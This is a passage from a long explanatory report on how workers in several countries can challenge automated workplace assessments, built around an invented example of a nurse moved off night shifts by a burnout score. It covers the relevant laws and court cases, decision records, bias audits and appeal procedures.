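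If the manager approved every flag unread, the decision was solely automated, and the kind of data used matters because the Act keeps a stricter rule for sensitive data, including health data. The hospital could use her sickness record or answers to a burnout questionnaire only if she had explicitly consented to all the processing behind the decision, or if the decision served a substantial public interest and was either necessary for a contract or had a basis in law. If the tool used only rotas and overtime, the hospital might argue that it had processed no health data. That argument is weak because the tool's purpose is to infer something about her health.

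A productivity score calculated from sales figures has no such protection. A British employer could let software dismiss the lowest scorers if it offered the safeguards and complied with unfair dismissal and discrimination law. Public Law Project's *written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* warned that the bill would remove people's right to meaningful human involvement in every significant decision that does not use sensitive data. That right is now gone for an employee scored on sales, who can ask for a person to intervene only after the software has decided.

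Employees of the intelligence services have even less protection. For them, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no one an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. An agency could avoid that classification by giving a supervisor the opportunity, even if the supervisor never used it.

### Australian work-safety law

In most of Australia, work health and safety laws require employers to protect workers' health, including their psychological health, so far as is reasonably practicable. Employers cannot transfer this duty, so a hospital that harms its staff with a badly designed tool cannot defend itself by saying that the vendor designed it.

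New South Wales went further in early 2026, when its parliament passed an amendment on "digital work systems", a term that covers algorithms, AI, automation, online platforms and software. When such a system allocates work, the employer must consider whether it results in excessive workloads, unreasonable performance measures, excessive surveillance or discriminatory decisions. Some provisions may not have commenced, so employers there may want to check which are in force.

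This avoids having to decide how much a manager contributed, because the duty is the same whether a person or a program set the pace of work. It also covers the simple formulas that the EU's AI Act leaves out. The amendment is aimed at employers like a warehouse that dismisses people for missing a relentless quota. It would do less for the nurse, because moving her to day shifts probably made her work safer, and a safety regulator has little reason to object to a loss of pay.

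Australian safety law also protects members of the armed forces. A court has convicted and fined the Department of Defence after the suicide of an air force technician whose supervisors were managing his performance. The case shows that a military employer can be prosecuted for how it handles a struggling member of staff, although it did not involve software.

### Liability for a vendor's tool in the United States

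The United States has no general federal law on automated decisions at work, so employees rely mainly on anti-discrimination laws. These laws help only when a result is connected to a protected characteristic, such as disability, sex, race or age.

*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, is testing whether a vendor can be liable under federal employment discrimination laws. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software, and none of them hired him. Workday argued that it was not the employer, but in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed much of the case to continue because the laws also cover an employer's agents. Mobley alleged that employers had delegated the traditional task of rejecting applicants to Workday. Lin contrasted this alleged role with that of a company that supplies a spreadsheet,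 whose software takes no part in choosing applicants. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age-discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether Workday's tools had discriminated against anyone.

The case concerns job applicants, but the reasoning could extend to employees. A vendor whose software automatically moved flagged nurses to other shifts would be doing the employer's job. If the software only shows a manager a probability, the vendor can more plausibly compare itself to a spreadsheet maker. Vendors therefore have a legal reason to insist that customers make every decision, even if the customers' managers don't have time to make it properly.

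California law reaches some vendors more directly. In *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* (2023), a case about medical screening of job applicants, the state's supreme court held that a business with at least five employees can itself be liable under the state's discrimination law when it carries out regulated activities as an employer's agent. A company that assesses existing staff for burnout on an employer's behalf might face similar liability.

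An employer remains liable for discrimination through a tool it bought. The Americans with Disabilities Act expressly forbids employers to take part in a contract or other arrangement that has the effect of subjecting their staff to disability discrimination. An employer can negotiate for the vendor to reimburse it, but the employee can still sue the employer. Federal agencies are less likely to help an employee if the tool is neutral on its face but harms one group more than others, because President Trump ordered them in April 2025 to give such cases low priority. Employees can still bring those claims themselves.

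The same Act restricts what employers may ask through a welfare tool. An employer may not require employees to undergo a medical examination or answer questions likely to reveal a disability unless the examination or questions are related to the job and necessary for the business. A compulsory burnout questionnaire with questions about depression could break this rule even if nobody acted on the answers. An employer may run a voluntary health programme, but must keep the medical information it collects confidential.

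An American nurse might also be able to challenge a change of shift. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), a police sergeant had been transferred to a post with the same pay but a less regular schedule. The Supreme Court held that an employee challenging a discriminatory transfer needs to show only "some harm" to the terms of her job. Losing a sixth of her pay would surely be enough, but the nurse would still have to show that the hospital had discriminated against her, because these laws provide no remedy if the tool was merely wrong.

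### California and Colorado

California has two sets of rules that treat human involvement differently. The employment discrimination regulations, which the Meta plaintiffs cite, cover systems that make a decision or help a person make one. An employer therefore cannot avoid them by having a manager review the score and make the final decision. If an employee sues, a court can consider whether the employer tested the tool for bias.

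The state's privacy regulations are narrower. From 1 January 2027, many larger businesses must give notice before they use automated technology for significant decisions, which include allocating work and setting pay, and in some cases must let people opt out. These duties apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business is exempt if someone who knows how to interpret the output considers it alongside other information and has the authority to change the decision. The regulations do not cover public employers or most non-profit ones, so they do not protect police officers or most nurses in charitable hospitals.

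Colorado passed a more ambitious law in 2024. It would have required employers and vendors to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and employers to carry out impact assessments. The legislature postponed the law and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law drops those general duties and instead requires information from vendors, notices to the people affected and, after an adverse decision, an explanation and human review. The state's attorney general enforces it, and employees cannot sue under it. No court has yet ruled on whether it covers a change of shift.

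### Soldiers and the limits of these laws

The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This would cover a model that a European army built to decide which soldiers are fit to deploy. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a commercial burnout tool that both armies and civilian hospitals buy. The vendor would have to comply with the Act to sell the tool to the hospitals, but an army might claim the exemption for its own use. That claim would be harder to sustain if an army hospital scored its civilian nurses, since their work has little to do with defence.

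EU law gives soldiers some protections at work. In a 2021 case about a Slovenian soldier's guard duty, the CJEU held that the EU's limits on working time can apply to routine peacetime service, though not to operations or certain kinds of training. A soldier might argue by analogy that a peacetime wellbeing score is an ordinary employment matter. But that argument could fail because the AI Act has its own, more broadly worded military exclusion.

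American soldiers face a much higher barrier. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court held that service members cannot sue the federal government for injuries that arise from their service. If the Army's model missed a soldier in danger, or an officer ignored a flag, the family generally could not sue for negligence. Since 2019, Congress has allowed claims for malpractice at military medical facilities, but the Department of Defense decides them itself. Federal appeals courts have also generally held that the main employment discrimination law does not protect uniformed personnel. The reasoning in *Mobley* would therefore be of little use to a soldier, because it makes a vendor liable as the agent of an employer that the law covers.

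A soldier could try to sue the vendor over a defective product. But under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a military contractor can escape liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. *Boyle* concerned a helicopter, but if courts applied the same defence to software, a vendor that had told the Army its model's error rate might be protected, as the Army is under *Feres*.

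Veterans are in a better position because they can sue over negligent care at a VA hospital. A family might have a claim if a clinician received a REACH VET flag and carelessly failed to act on it. A family whose relative was never flagged would have a harder case, because the government is immune from claims over decisions that involve policy judgement. The decision to flag 0.1% of patients, given the staff available to call them, is probably one of those.

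## Records and audits needed to reconstruct a decision

A nurse who complains, a family that sues and an inspector who investigates have to find out what happened, often months later. By then the hospital may have corrected its rota data, the vendor may have retrained the model, and the manager may misremember. Brandes (2026) observes in *Record Sufficiency* that organisations usually keep the data behind a decision and the result. They less often record the step between them, such as who applied which rule and with what limits.

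### A record of the nurse's case

In this invented example, the nurse's hospital stored all but the last of the following entries on the day her manager took her off night shifts. It added the last entry three months later.

| Entry | What the hospital stored | Question it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | A copy of her rota, overtime and absences for January to March, and her questionnaire answers | Were the facts about her correct? |
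| Model version | Version 2.3, retrained in November | Can anyone repeat the calculation? |
| Score | 0.61 | How far above the threshold was she? |
| Threshold and its author | 0.55, set by the workforce director to produce about forty flags | Who decided that a score like hers needed action, and why? |
| What the manager saw | A "high risk" label, without the score, the tool's error rate or her night premium | What could the manager have known? |
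| Time spent | Four minutes, with no conversation | Did the manager look into her case? |
| Reasons | "Flagged as high risk. Moved for her welfare." | Did the manager rely on anything except the flag? |
| Action taken | No nights from 4 May, which cuts her pay by £144 a week | What did the flag cost her? |
| Outcome | On 3 August she is as tired as before and has lost £1,872 | Did the change help? |

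This record is good even though the decision was bad. The manager can still say that the tool flagged her and that the flag was hard to ignore, but a reviewer can see that the manager never spoke to her. The reviewer can also see that the screen left out her premium, which was the hospital's fault. Brandes likewise separates the quality of a record from the quality of the decision, because an accurate record of a wrong decision lets someone find the error.

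The hospital has to copy the input data, because the live rota may have changed by the time someone checks it. It also has to keep the version of the model that produced her score. Without both, nobody could recalculate the score with a mistake removed. This is part of the problem of proof that the former Meta employees face.

Brandes judges a record by whether a reader can use it to explain, repeat and challenge the decision, and to see what the decision may be relied on for. By that test, the nurse's record needs two more entries. One would state that the flag does not establish that she is ill or that night shifts are the cause. Without it, her next manager could mistake "high risk" for a diagnosis. The other would set out where and on what grounds she can object.

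### Complete records that are false or empty

The manager should write down the reasons for a decision when making it. A later account may be accurate, but Brandes points out that a reader cannot tell it from an excuse. The US Supreme Court applies a similar rule to federal agencies, which must defend a decision on the grounds they gave when they made it.

Software can check whether a decision record is complete, but not whether it is true. Brandes tested an earlier format for these records on 164 deliberately damaged examples. The basic check rejected every record that lacked a required section, but it accepted one in which the rule, the limits and the way to challenge the decision were all blank. Stricter checks can detect blanks, but a well-formed false record passes all of them. If the manager wrote "discussed childcare with her" without having spoken to the nurse about it, only evidence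 from outside the manager's control would show that the entry was false. The simplest safeguard is to let the nurse read the entry and add her own account.

Real records are often uninformative too. Brandes examined 25 statements that online platforms had published to explain why they restricted users' content, and 18 had no free-text explanation of why the item fell under the rule. The count is rough, since a language model graded the statements and Brandes checked its grades. A personnel record that reads only "flagged as high risk" likewise omits the reason for the flag.

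Automatic logs provide only part of what is needed to reconstruct a decision. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes a tool for checking compliance with the EU's AI Act, lists the fields a log should contain, including the system, time, input, output and operator. It gives the Act's minimum retention period as six months. One of the Army's suicide models makes predictions over 24 months, so a log deleted after six months would be gone long before anyone could check them. A log with these fields would also omit the manager's reasons. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can technically satisfy the recording duty without showing that effective human oversight was possible.

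The outcome is the hardest entry to complete, because the institution may never learn of it. A presentation on veterans' suicides published by ISCTM, a scientific society for clinical trials, reports that VA's local sites identify only about one in three suicides among veterans in VA care. VA has to obtain the rest from national death records. An army that relied on its commanders' reports could undercount suicides in a similar way, which would make its model appear to miss fewer people than it does.

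### A public register of tools

A decision record helps someone who already knows that a tool contributed to the decision. The campaign group Privacy International wants employers to publish a register of every algorithm that affects how they manage workers. It wrote *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* with gig-economy platforms in mind but argues that the same demands suit other employers.

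Each entry would describe the tool's purpose, its inputs and their relative importance, and whether its output is advisory or decisive. It would also state:

- at which points a person makes a decision, and how long they have to make it
- what authority and training the reviewers have
- how much staff time, in full-time posts, the employer dedicates to review, and how long a review should take
- who develops and updates the tool, what has changed, and whether the employer consulted workers

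The staffing figures are the most useful part because readers can use them to calculate whether the reviews have enough time. If the nurse's hospital assigned a tenth of a full-time post to reviews, staff would have about 15 hours for them over four weeks, but forty half-hour conversations would take 20 hours. Her union could point out the shortfall before the tool flagged anyone.

If auditors have too little capacity, some cases may go unreviewed. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) reports a simulation in which language models, not people, allocated resources and audited the results. When the auditor could review only one case per turn, the share of cases it reviewed fell from 100% to 65.6%, though its judgement of those cases was no worse. Reviewing the riskiest decisions first recovered most of the lost coverage.

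Privacy International's sample register entry for a tool that flags workers for dismissal shows how easily a register can be incomplete or inconsistent. It lists ten trained reviewers but not how many cases they review or how long they have for each, so readers can't tell whether ten is enough. It also reports that reviewers overturned 10% of decisions from 2021 to 2024, although it says the tool was first used in October 2023. The entry is only an illustration, but publishing a real one would at least let a worker notice such a discrepancy and ask about it.

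Some public bodies already publish lists of the AI tools they use. VA's 2024 inventory listed 227 uses of AI, including REACH VET, according to Government Executive (2025). Such lists depend on the honesty and diligence of whoever compiles them. City & State (2026) reported that a state audit criticised New York City for relying on its agencies to report their own AI tools. An auditor could compare the register with the institution's software purchases to find undeclared tools.

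### Impact assessments before use

In an impact assessment, an institution works out who a tool could harm, how badly, and how to prevent the harm. The nurse's hospital could have run the burnout model on the previous year's records without showing managers the results. If it had then asked the payroll office how much each flagged nurse would lose by giving up nights, it would have found the £144 loss before any nurse incurred it.

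An assessment is useful only if the hospital can still change its plans. In another of Privacy International's sample entries, the company finishes its assessment two weeks before it starts using a facial recognition system, and it has not consulted workers. By then it has probably signed the contract. Privacy International wants employers to publish their assessments, justify anything they remove and document later changes.

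An assessment is still a forecast, usually made by an institution that wants to use the tool. The hospital might sincerely expect managers to respond to flags by talking to staff, then find that they change rotas instead. It should therefore set limits in advance, such as the largest acceptable share of flags that end in a pay cut, and have someone check during use whether it has exceeded them.

### What New York City's bias audits leave out

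New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, requires employers to have an independent auditor examine certain automated hiring and promotion tools every year. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, or gives them high scores, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio. American auditors commonly treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign.

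The employer must publish a summary, but few seem to. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) cites a study of 391 employers in which only 5% had posted an audit. Of the posted audits, 96% reported ratios above 0.80. Some of the other employers may have decided that the law did not apply to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule a human judgement.

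New York City has not carefully checked the published audits of AI hiring tools either. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies. City officials had examined 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about these tools to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the responsible department.

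The audits would be too narrow even if the rules were better enforced. They do not cover age, disability or leave, so a promotion score that counted sick leave as low output could pass. They also do not measure whether the scores are accurate. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules do not specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole decision process. The rules would not require an audit of the nurse's tool, because a change of shift is neither hiring nor promotion.

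Even the comparison between groups can mislead. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. Suppose a tool scores 100 women and 100 men, and half of each group is above the median. The impact ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity. But if nine of the ten highest scores belong to women, an institution that acts on the top 5% will act on nine women and one man.

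Galdón-Clavell, who runs an auditing company and so has an interest in wider audits, examined the whole hiring process run by Barcelona's public employment agency. Women made up 51.5% of the registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference small enough to be chance, so an audit of the overall result alone would have found nothing wrong. But for jobs with mid-range salaries, the agency shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men, a ratio of 0.79. For full-time jobs the ratio was 0.76.

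She could not determine what caused these gaps, because the agency's staff had kept no record of their search terms or their reasons for rejecting people, and the vendor did not disclose how its software ranked them. A single audit would not have been enough either, since the gap between men and women in shortlisting shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022.

An institution that cannot inspect a vendor's model may try to correct the model's results instead. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six such corrections on a model that predicts which students will struggle, using 168,550 student records from a Canadian college. The corrections moved errors from one group to another without consistently reducing them, and two of the corrections favoured groups that were already better off. The measures on a college's dashboard could look fairer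 while the same students went without help. A hospital should therefore negotiate an auditor's access to the model before signing the contract.

### How record-keeping changes the work it records

More records are not always better. *Accountability Capture* argues that an organisation has to rearrange work to make it recordable, and that people then adapt to the recording. Its survey covered 100 practitioners who managed, built or used algorithmic systems. Fifty-eight said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those called the changes positive. Some reported colleagues had become more careful.

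However, 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade it. One described people making "mass changes to information" to meet their targets and reversing them after the audit. 47% said their organisation used the records to monitor or improve staff performance. Some respondents described colleagues becoming depressed or less focused. The participants came from an online panel and described their own workplaces, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

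Nearly every entry in the nurse's record could cause problems. If the hospital records how long managers spend on each case, they may leave the screen open while they do something else, and the hospital may begin to rank them by speed. If managers have to write down what a nurse tells them about her sleep and her children, the hospital acquires a file on her private life, and she may tell her manager less.

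The hospital can reduce these risks by restricting access to the record and deleting it after a fixed period, as it should with the flag itself. The nurse and her appeal reviewer should still see the whole record. The manager can write "she gave a family reason for preferring nights" and leave out the details.

Chicago's police department has adopted a similar limit for its peer support programme, in which volunteer officers help colleagues. Since 2025 the volunteers have entered the number of contacts and referrals they make, but not what anyone discussed. Commanders can see where demand is rising without learning who is struggling. But nobody can use these records to judge whether a volunteer gave good advice.

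Limiting access to records reduces surveillance but does not stop people from tailoring what they write. A log that reveals every alteration would help detect changes made for an audit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends such logs for autonomous AI agents. But these logs would not show whether a statement was false when first written.

Deletion can also destroy evidence of unfairness. *Accountability Capture* cites a British police force whose facial recognition system deleted the images of people it did not recognise. This protected their privacy but made it harder to assess whether the system was fair. A hospital has the same conflict over staff whom its tool never flags. To count missed cases, it would have to store a burnout estimate for everyone. It could replace names with codes and give the key to an outside auditor to keep the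 scores from managers, but it would still hold sensitive data on people who had never benefited from it.

### Checking that a procedure works

An audit can confirm that an institution has a procedure without showing whether the procedure works. In August 2026, the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up to OIG's Evaluation of CPD's Peer and Supervisory Wellness Support Strategies* found that the police had fully implemented ten of the thirteen recommendations made in 2022 about wellness support for officers, and substantially implemented the other three. The report covered programmes run by people, namely peer support and supervisors' duty to notice struggling officers, and did not assess a scoring tool.

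The inspectors relied on the department's answers and documents, did little observation or testing, and stated that they had made no finding on effectiveness. The department reported that the average score on a quiz about its trauma programme rose from 59% before an online course to 86% afterwards. This shows that staff learned the material, but not that a sergeant is now more likely to notice an officer in distress. The follow-up is useful evidence that the department did what it had promised, and would be misleading only if cited as proof that officers were better off.

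GAO's *Veteran Suicide* (2022) reviewed REACH VET. Like the Chicago inspectors, GAO reported how many of the required steps staff had completed, using VA's own figures. But GAO also did its own comparison of the veterans whom the model had flagged with those whose medical files carried a clinician's warning of high suicide risk. Of the 98,814 veterans flagged between February 2017 and June 2021, 76% had no such warning beforehand.

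GAO correctly concluded that the model finds people whom other methods have not identified, but clinicians later added a warning for only about 7% of them. The calls may have helped in time, or most of these veterans may never have been in acute danger. Comparing the two lists cannot show which explanation is right. GAO relied on VA's own studies for evidence of the programme's benefits. Officials at all seven facilities GAO contacted said they already knew most of the flagged veterans.

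The review also revealed a gap in the records. Of 351,234 flags, 72% were for veterans the model had flagged before. Staff do not have to contact these veterans again, and a clinician who decides that no change in care is needed does not have to write anything down. If one of these veterans later died, the file might not show whether the clinician had considered the latest flag or overlooked it.

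Completion rates can also be misleading because they leave out patients who were never screened. VA separately requires staff to ask every patient about suicide each year. MDedge, a medical news service, reports that 82% of patients whose answers raised concern received a full evaluation the same day, but that the national screening rate was below 60% in 2023. If unscreened patients were as likely to be at risk as screened patients, fewer than half of those who needed an evaluation got one that day.

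## How a person can challenge an assessment

A good record helps the nurse only if she can use it to change the decision. Her burnout score was 0.61, above the threshold of 0.55. Suppose she appeals on 3 August, after losing £1,872, and the hospital's files wrongly credit her with five overtime shifts that a colleague with the same surname worked.

| Step | What should happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
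| Notice | The hospital tells her that a tool flagged her, what will change and how to object | Her manager says only that the change is for her welfare |
| Data and reasons | She receives her data, her score, the threshold and the manager's reasons | The hospital sends a brochure about the tool |
| Correction | The hospital removes the five shifts and recalculates her score as 0.52 | Nobody kept the version of the model that scored her |
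| Fresh decision | An appeal reviewer hears from her and decides again, with authority to depart from the score | The reviewer checks only that the manager followed the procedure |
| Protection while the appeal is pending | She receives her £144 a week until the reviewer decides, and nobody holds the appeal against her | She cannot afford to wait and gives up |
| Remedy | The hospital offers her nights back, repays the £1,872 and deletes the flag | She gets her shifts back, but the next manager still sees "high risk" |
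| Repair | The hospital looks for other staff whose records it has mixed up | It corrects her file alone |

A failure at one step can make the later ones useless. If her manager never mentions the tool, she has no reason to ask for her score, and the overtime error stays in her file.

### The right to an explanation

If the nurse worked in Dublin, the GDPR would let her obtain the personal data the hospital holds about her, whether or not a person made the decision. If the decision was solely automated, she could also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what that phrase requires.

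The case concerned a customer, not an employee. A mobile phone operator refused her a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. The agency told her it had weighted certain facts about her equally, and the score it disclosed indicated very good credit. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not properly explained the assessment. The city of Vienna declined to enforce that ruling, and a second court asked the CJEU what the agency had to tell her.

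The CJEU held that the agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The agency might instead tell her how far different data would have changed the result. It might be enough to tell the nurse that without the five extra shifts, she would have scored 0.52 and the tool would not have flagged her.

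She could act on that explanation immediately, but a hospital could also choose one that is true but useless, such as that she would have been below the threshold with ten more years' experience. She should therefore be able to name the entries she doubts and ask what her score would be without them.

Dun & Bradstreet also argued that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a company must give disputed secrets to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A country cannot do as Austria had done and rule out access in advance whenever a trade secret is at stake. The procedure can also expose a false explanation, because a judge can compare what the company told the customer with what its software did. But it is slow, as more than five years passed between the customer's first court victory and the CJEU's ruling.

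This right to an explanation covers only decisions that fall under Article 22. If the manager genuinely weighed the flag, the Dublin nurse would have to rely on Article 86 of the AI Act, which covers decisions people make based on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must believe it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She could then ask the hospital for a clear and meaningful explanation of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 does not entitle her to a correction or a new decision.

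It is also unclear when employees can start to use Article 86. The article is outside the chapter of the Act that the EU postponed, but it depends on that chapter's classification of high-risk systems. That classification takes effect for employment tools on 2 December 2027. The British nurse cannot use Article 86 at all. She can obtain her data under British law, but British courts do not have to follow the CJEU's 2025 ruling.

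### The Houston teachers' scores

An employee who has her data may still be unable to check the calculation. Teachers in Houston, Texas, had this problem after 2011, when their school district began to score them with software from SAS. The software compared the progress of each teacher's students in standardised tests with the state average. Each teacher then received one of five ratings, based on the result and its margin of error.

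The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) describes how much depended on these ratings. Between 2012 and 2014, student performance counted for half of a teacher's appraisal. In 2012 the school district made low scores a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract, and it set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. It also evaluated principals on whether the school district met that goal.

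Nine teachers and their union sued. SAS kept its algorithms secret even from the district, which did not audit the scores. The teachers' expert had far more access to the computer code than any teacher, but still could not reproduce the scores. The district accepted that mistakes could happen but told teachers it could not recalculate one teacher's score in isolation. It would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change every other teacher's score.

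Under Texas law, a teacher facing dismissal could bring a representative, cross-examine witnesses and present evidence to a hearing examiner. Judge Stephen Smith nevertheless found that teachers had "no meaningful way" to make sure their scores were correct. He relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have their urine samples retested because the samples no longer existed. Smith also found it incredible that a hearing officer would freely disregard a score that the district used to identify ineffective teachers.

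His ruling allowed the teachers to continue only with their claim that the district threatened their jobs without due process, the fair procedure that the US Constitution requires. It did not decide whether the district had broken the law. Smith dismissed their claims that the scores were irrational, too vague or a breach of equal protection, because the Constitution allows governments to use blunt tools. The teachers could therefore argue that they were entitled to check the calculation of their scores, but not that a correctly calculated score was too poor a measure of teaching to be constitutional.

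The two sides settled in October 2017 (Education Week, 2017). The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said the settlement effectively ended dismissals based on the scores, because the district had no contractor able or willing to meet the court's standards.

Few employees could bring the same claim. The due-process rule binds public employers, not companies such as Meta, and it protects a job only if the employee has a legal right to keep it. If a nurse lost only her extra pay for night shifts, her claim would probably fail. But her hospital can avoid Houston's problem by requiring the vendor, when it buys the tool, to recalculate any individual's score free on request.

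Correcting her score affects nobody else because the hospital uses a fixed threshold. But when an employer ranks staff for redundancy, moving one person up the list moves another down, so the employer should give the second person notice and a chance to appeal too.

### Who has to prove that the tool was right

If neither side can establish whether a score is correct, the result of a challenge depends on who has the burden of proof. The British Post Office wrongly placed that burden on the subpostmasters who ran its branches in disputes over Horizon, accounting software supplied by Fujitsu. Like an employee with a risk score, they had to answer for a computer's output that they could not inspect, although they were independent contractors and Horizon did not assess anyone's welfare or performance.

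From 1999, the Post Office's Horizon accounting software showed branch account shortfalls that often did not exist. The Post Office demanded that subpostmasters pay the difference, and it prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon data. The subpostmasters could see the totals but not the technical records that might have revealed a fault. Staff at Fujitsu, which supplied the software, could also alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years.

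The law of evidence made it harder for people prosecuted by the Post Office to defend themselves. Until 2000, a prosecutor in England who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, and courts then presumed that a computer had worked unless somebody produced evidence that it had not. In 2021 the Court of Appeal found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating each shortfall as a real loss and leaving the accused to prove otherwise. The public inquiry reported in 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

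A staff appeal has lower stakes than a criminal trial, but the institution again holds most of the evidence. British discrimination law offers a fairer way to divide the burden of proof. Once an employee establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that it did not discriminate. Similarly, once the nurse points to a wrong entry or a score that does not fit her circumstances, the hospital should have to show that its data and calculation were right. If it cannot, the reviewer should ignore the score and decide based on the other evidence.

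If an employee challenges a change of shift that was based on an automated score, the hospital would have to check that employee's data and reproduce the score. It would also have to justify the change separately, because even a correct score may be a poor reason for it. It would not have to prove that the software is free of errors, which nobody can do for complex software.

### Reviewers with the power to change the result

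In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers, some of them British, against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed the accounts of several drivers it accused of fraud. It argued that these decisions were not solely automated because its risk team in Kraków had examined the cases. A lower court had accepted that argument in 2021.

The appeal court considered the team's involvement little more than symbolic, because Uber had failed to show what qualifications and knowledge the team had, and nobody had heard the drivers' side before closing their accounts. It ordered Uber to explain the decisions and held that protecting its trade secrets did not justify giving the drivers no explanation. Later that year, another Dutch court found that Uber had not complied and owed €584,000 in penalties.

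The Ola case was about access to information, not dismissal. The appeal court required the company to explain how it used fraud-probability scores and earnings profiles in automated decisions about drivers.

The nurse's manager looked at a label for four minutes and never spoke to her, so he or she was hardly more involved than Uber's risk team. The person reviewing her appeal could repeat the mistake by reading the same file and agreeing with it. The reviewer should be outside the manager's chain of command, hear from the nurse, and form a provisional view before seeing the score. The hospital should also avoid targets like Houston's, which made one result much easier to reach than the other.

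A new decision can still go against her. If she tells the reviewer that she fell asleep while driving home from a night shift, the reviewer might keep her on day shifts even though her corrected score is below the threshold. She would still lose her night shifts, but for a reason that is about her and that she can respond to.

Regulators can also punish an employer or platform that has no real human review. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for closing drivers' accounts with no human involvement, according to the French regulator CNIL's statement *Automated decisions* (2026). Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the investigation covered practices between 2018 and 2022, and that low customer ratings or suspected fraud could trigger a suspension. Uber said that its policies include human reviews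 and that it would appeal, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. A fine this large gives other companies a reason to review such decisions properly, but it does not repay drivers' lost earnings, and it came up to eight years after the suspensions.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, sets much shorter deadlines for people who work through apps. A platform that restricts or closes a worker's account, or refuses payment, must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker requests a review, the platform has two weeks to reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, if necessary by changing the system or stopping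 its use.

These duties apply even when software only supports a decision, so a platform cannot avoid them by having someone approve the result. They would suit the nurse's case well, but they do not bind a hospital that employs her directly, because it is not a platform. Simet and Bacciarelli point out in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026) that app-based work has spread to health and care. A nurse who books her shifts through an app could therefore have a right to an answer within two weeks that a permanent colleague on the same ward lacks.

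Most of the roughly 43 million people who work through platforms in the EU are still waiting for these rights. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia put the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026 (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive. Writing the day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted only three countries, leaving out Lithuania, and found that eight, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

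In a country that has missed the deadline, a worker generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company, though the GDPR still applies. The European Commission can put pressure on late governments by taking them to the CJEU, but this does not reopen a worker's closed account. In 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for its delay in adopting a directive on whistle-blowers.

### People the tool never flagged

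All these rights depend on a decision that somebody can challenge. Suppose a colleague of the nurse is just as exhausted but scores 0.54. Like the veterans whom REACH VET does not flag, she has no decision to appeal. The simplest remedy is to offer the same help to anyone who asks, so she doesn't have to prove the tool wrong. But some people in danger will not ask, as the Army's questionnaires show.

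Someone outside the programme should review cases that the tool missed. After a suicide, a suicide attempt or a collapse at work, the reviewer should find out what the person's score was and which facts it didn't take into account. A score just below the threshold would be a reason to reconsider the threshold. A low score might mean that the file omitted a hospital admission, which the data owner should then correct. If the file was complete, the model may need work. Relatives, colleagues and unions should be able to request this review, because an institution may prefer not to examine its own failure.

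Reviewing serious events is far more efficient than checking unflagged people at random. In the earlier illustration, the Army model missed 61 attempts among 75,000 unflagged soldiers. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged soldiers would include fewer than one of those attempts on average. Random checks work better for common problems. If one in ten unflagged nurses is burned out, interviewing 50 unflagged nurses would identify about five who are.

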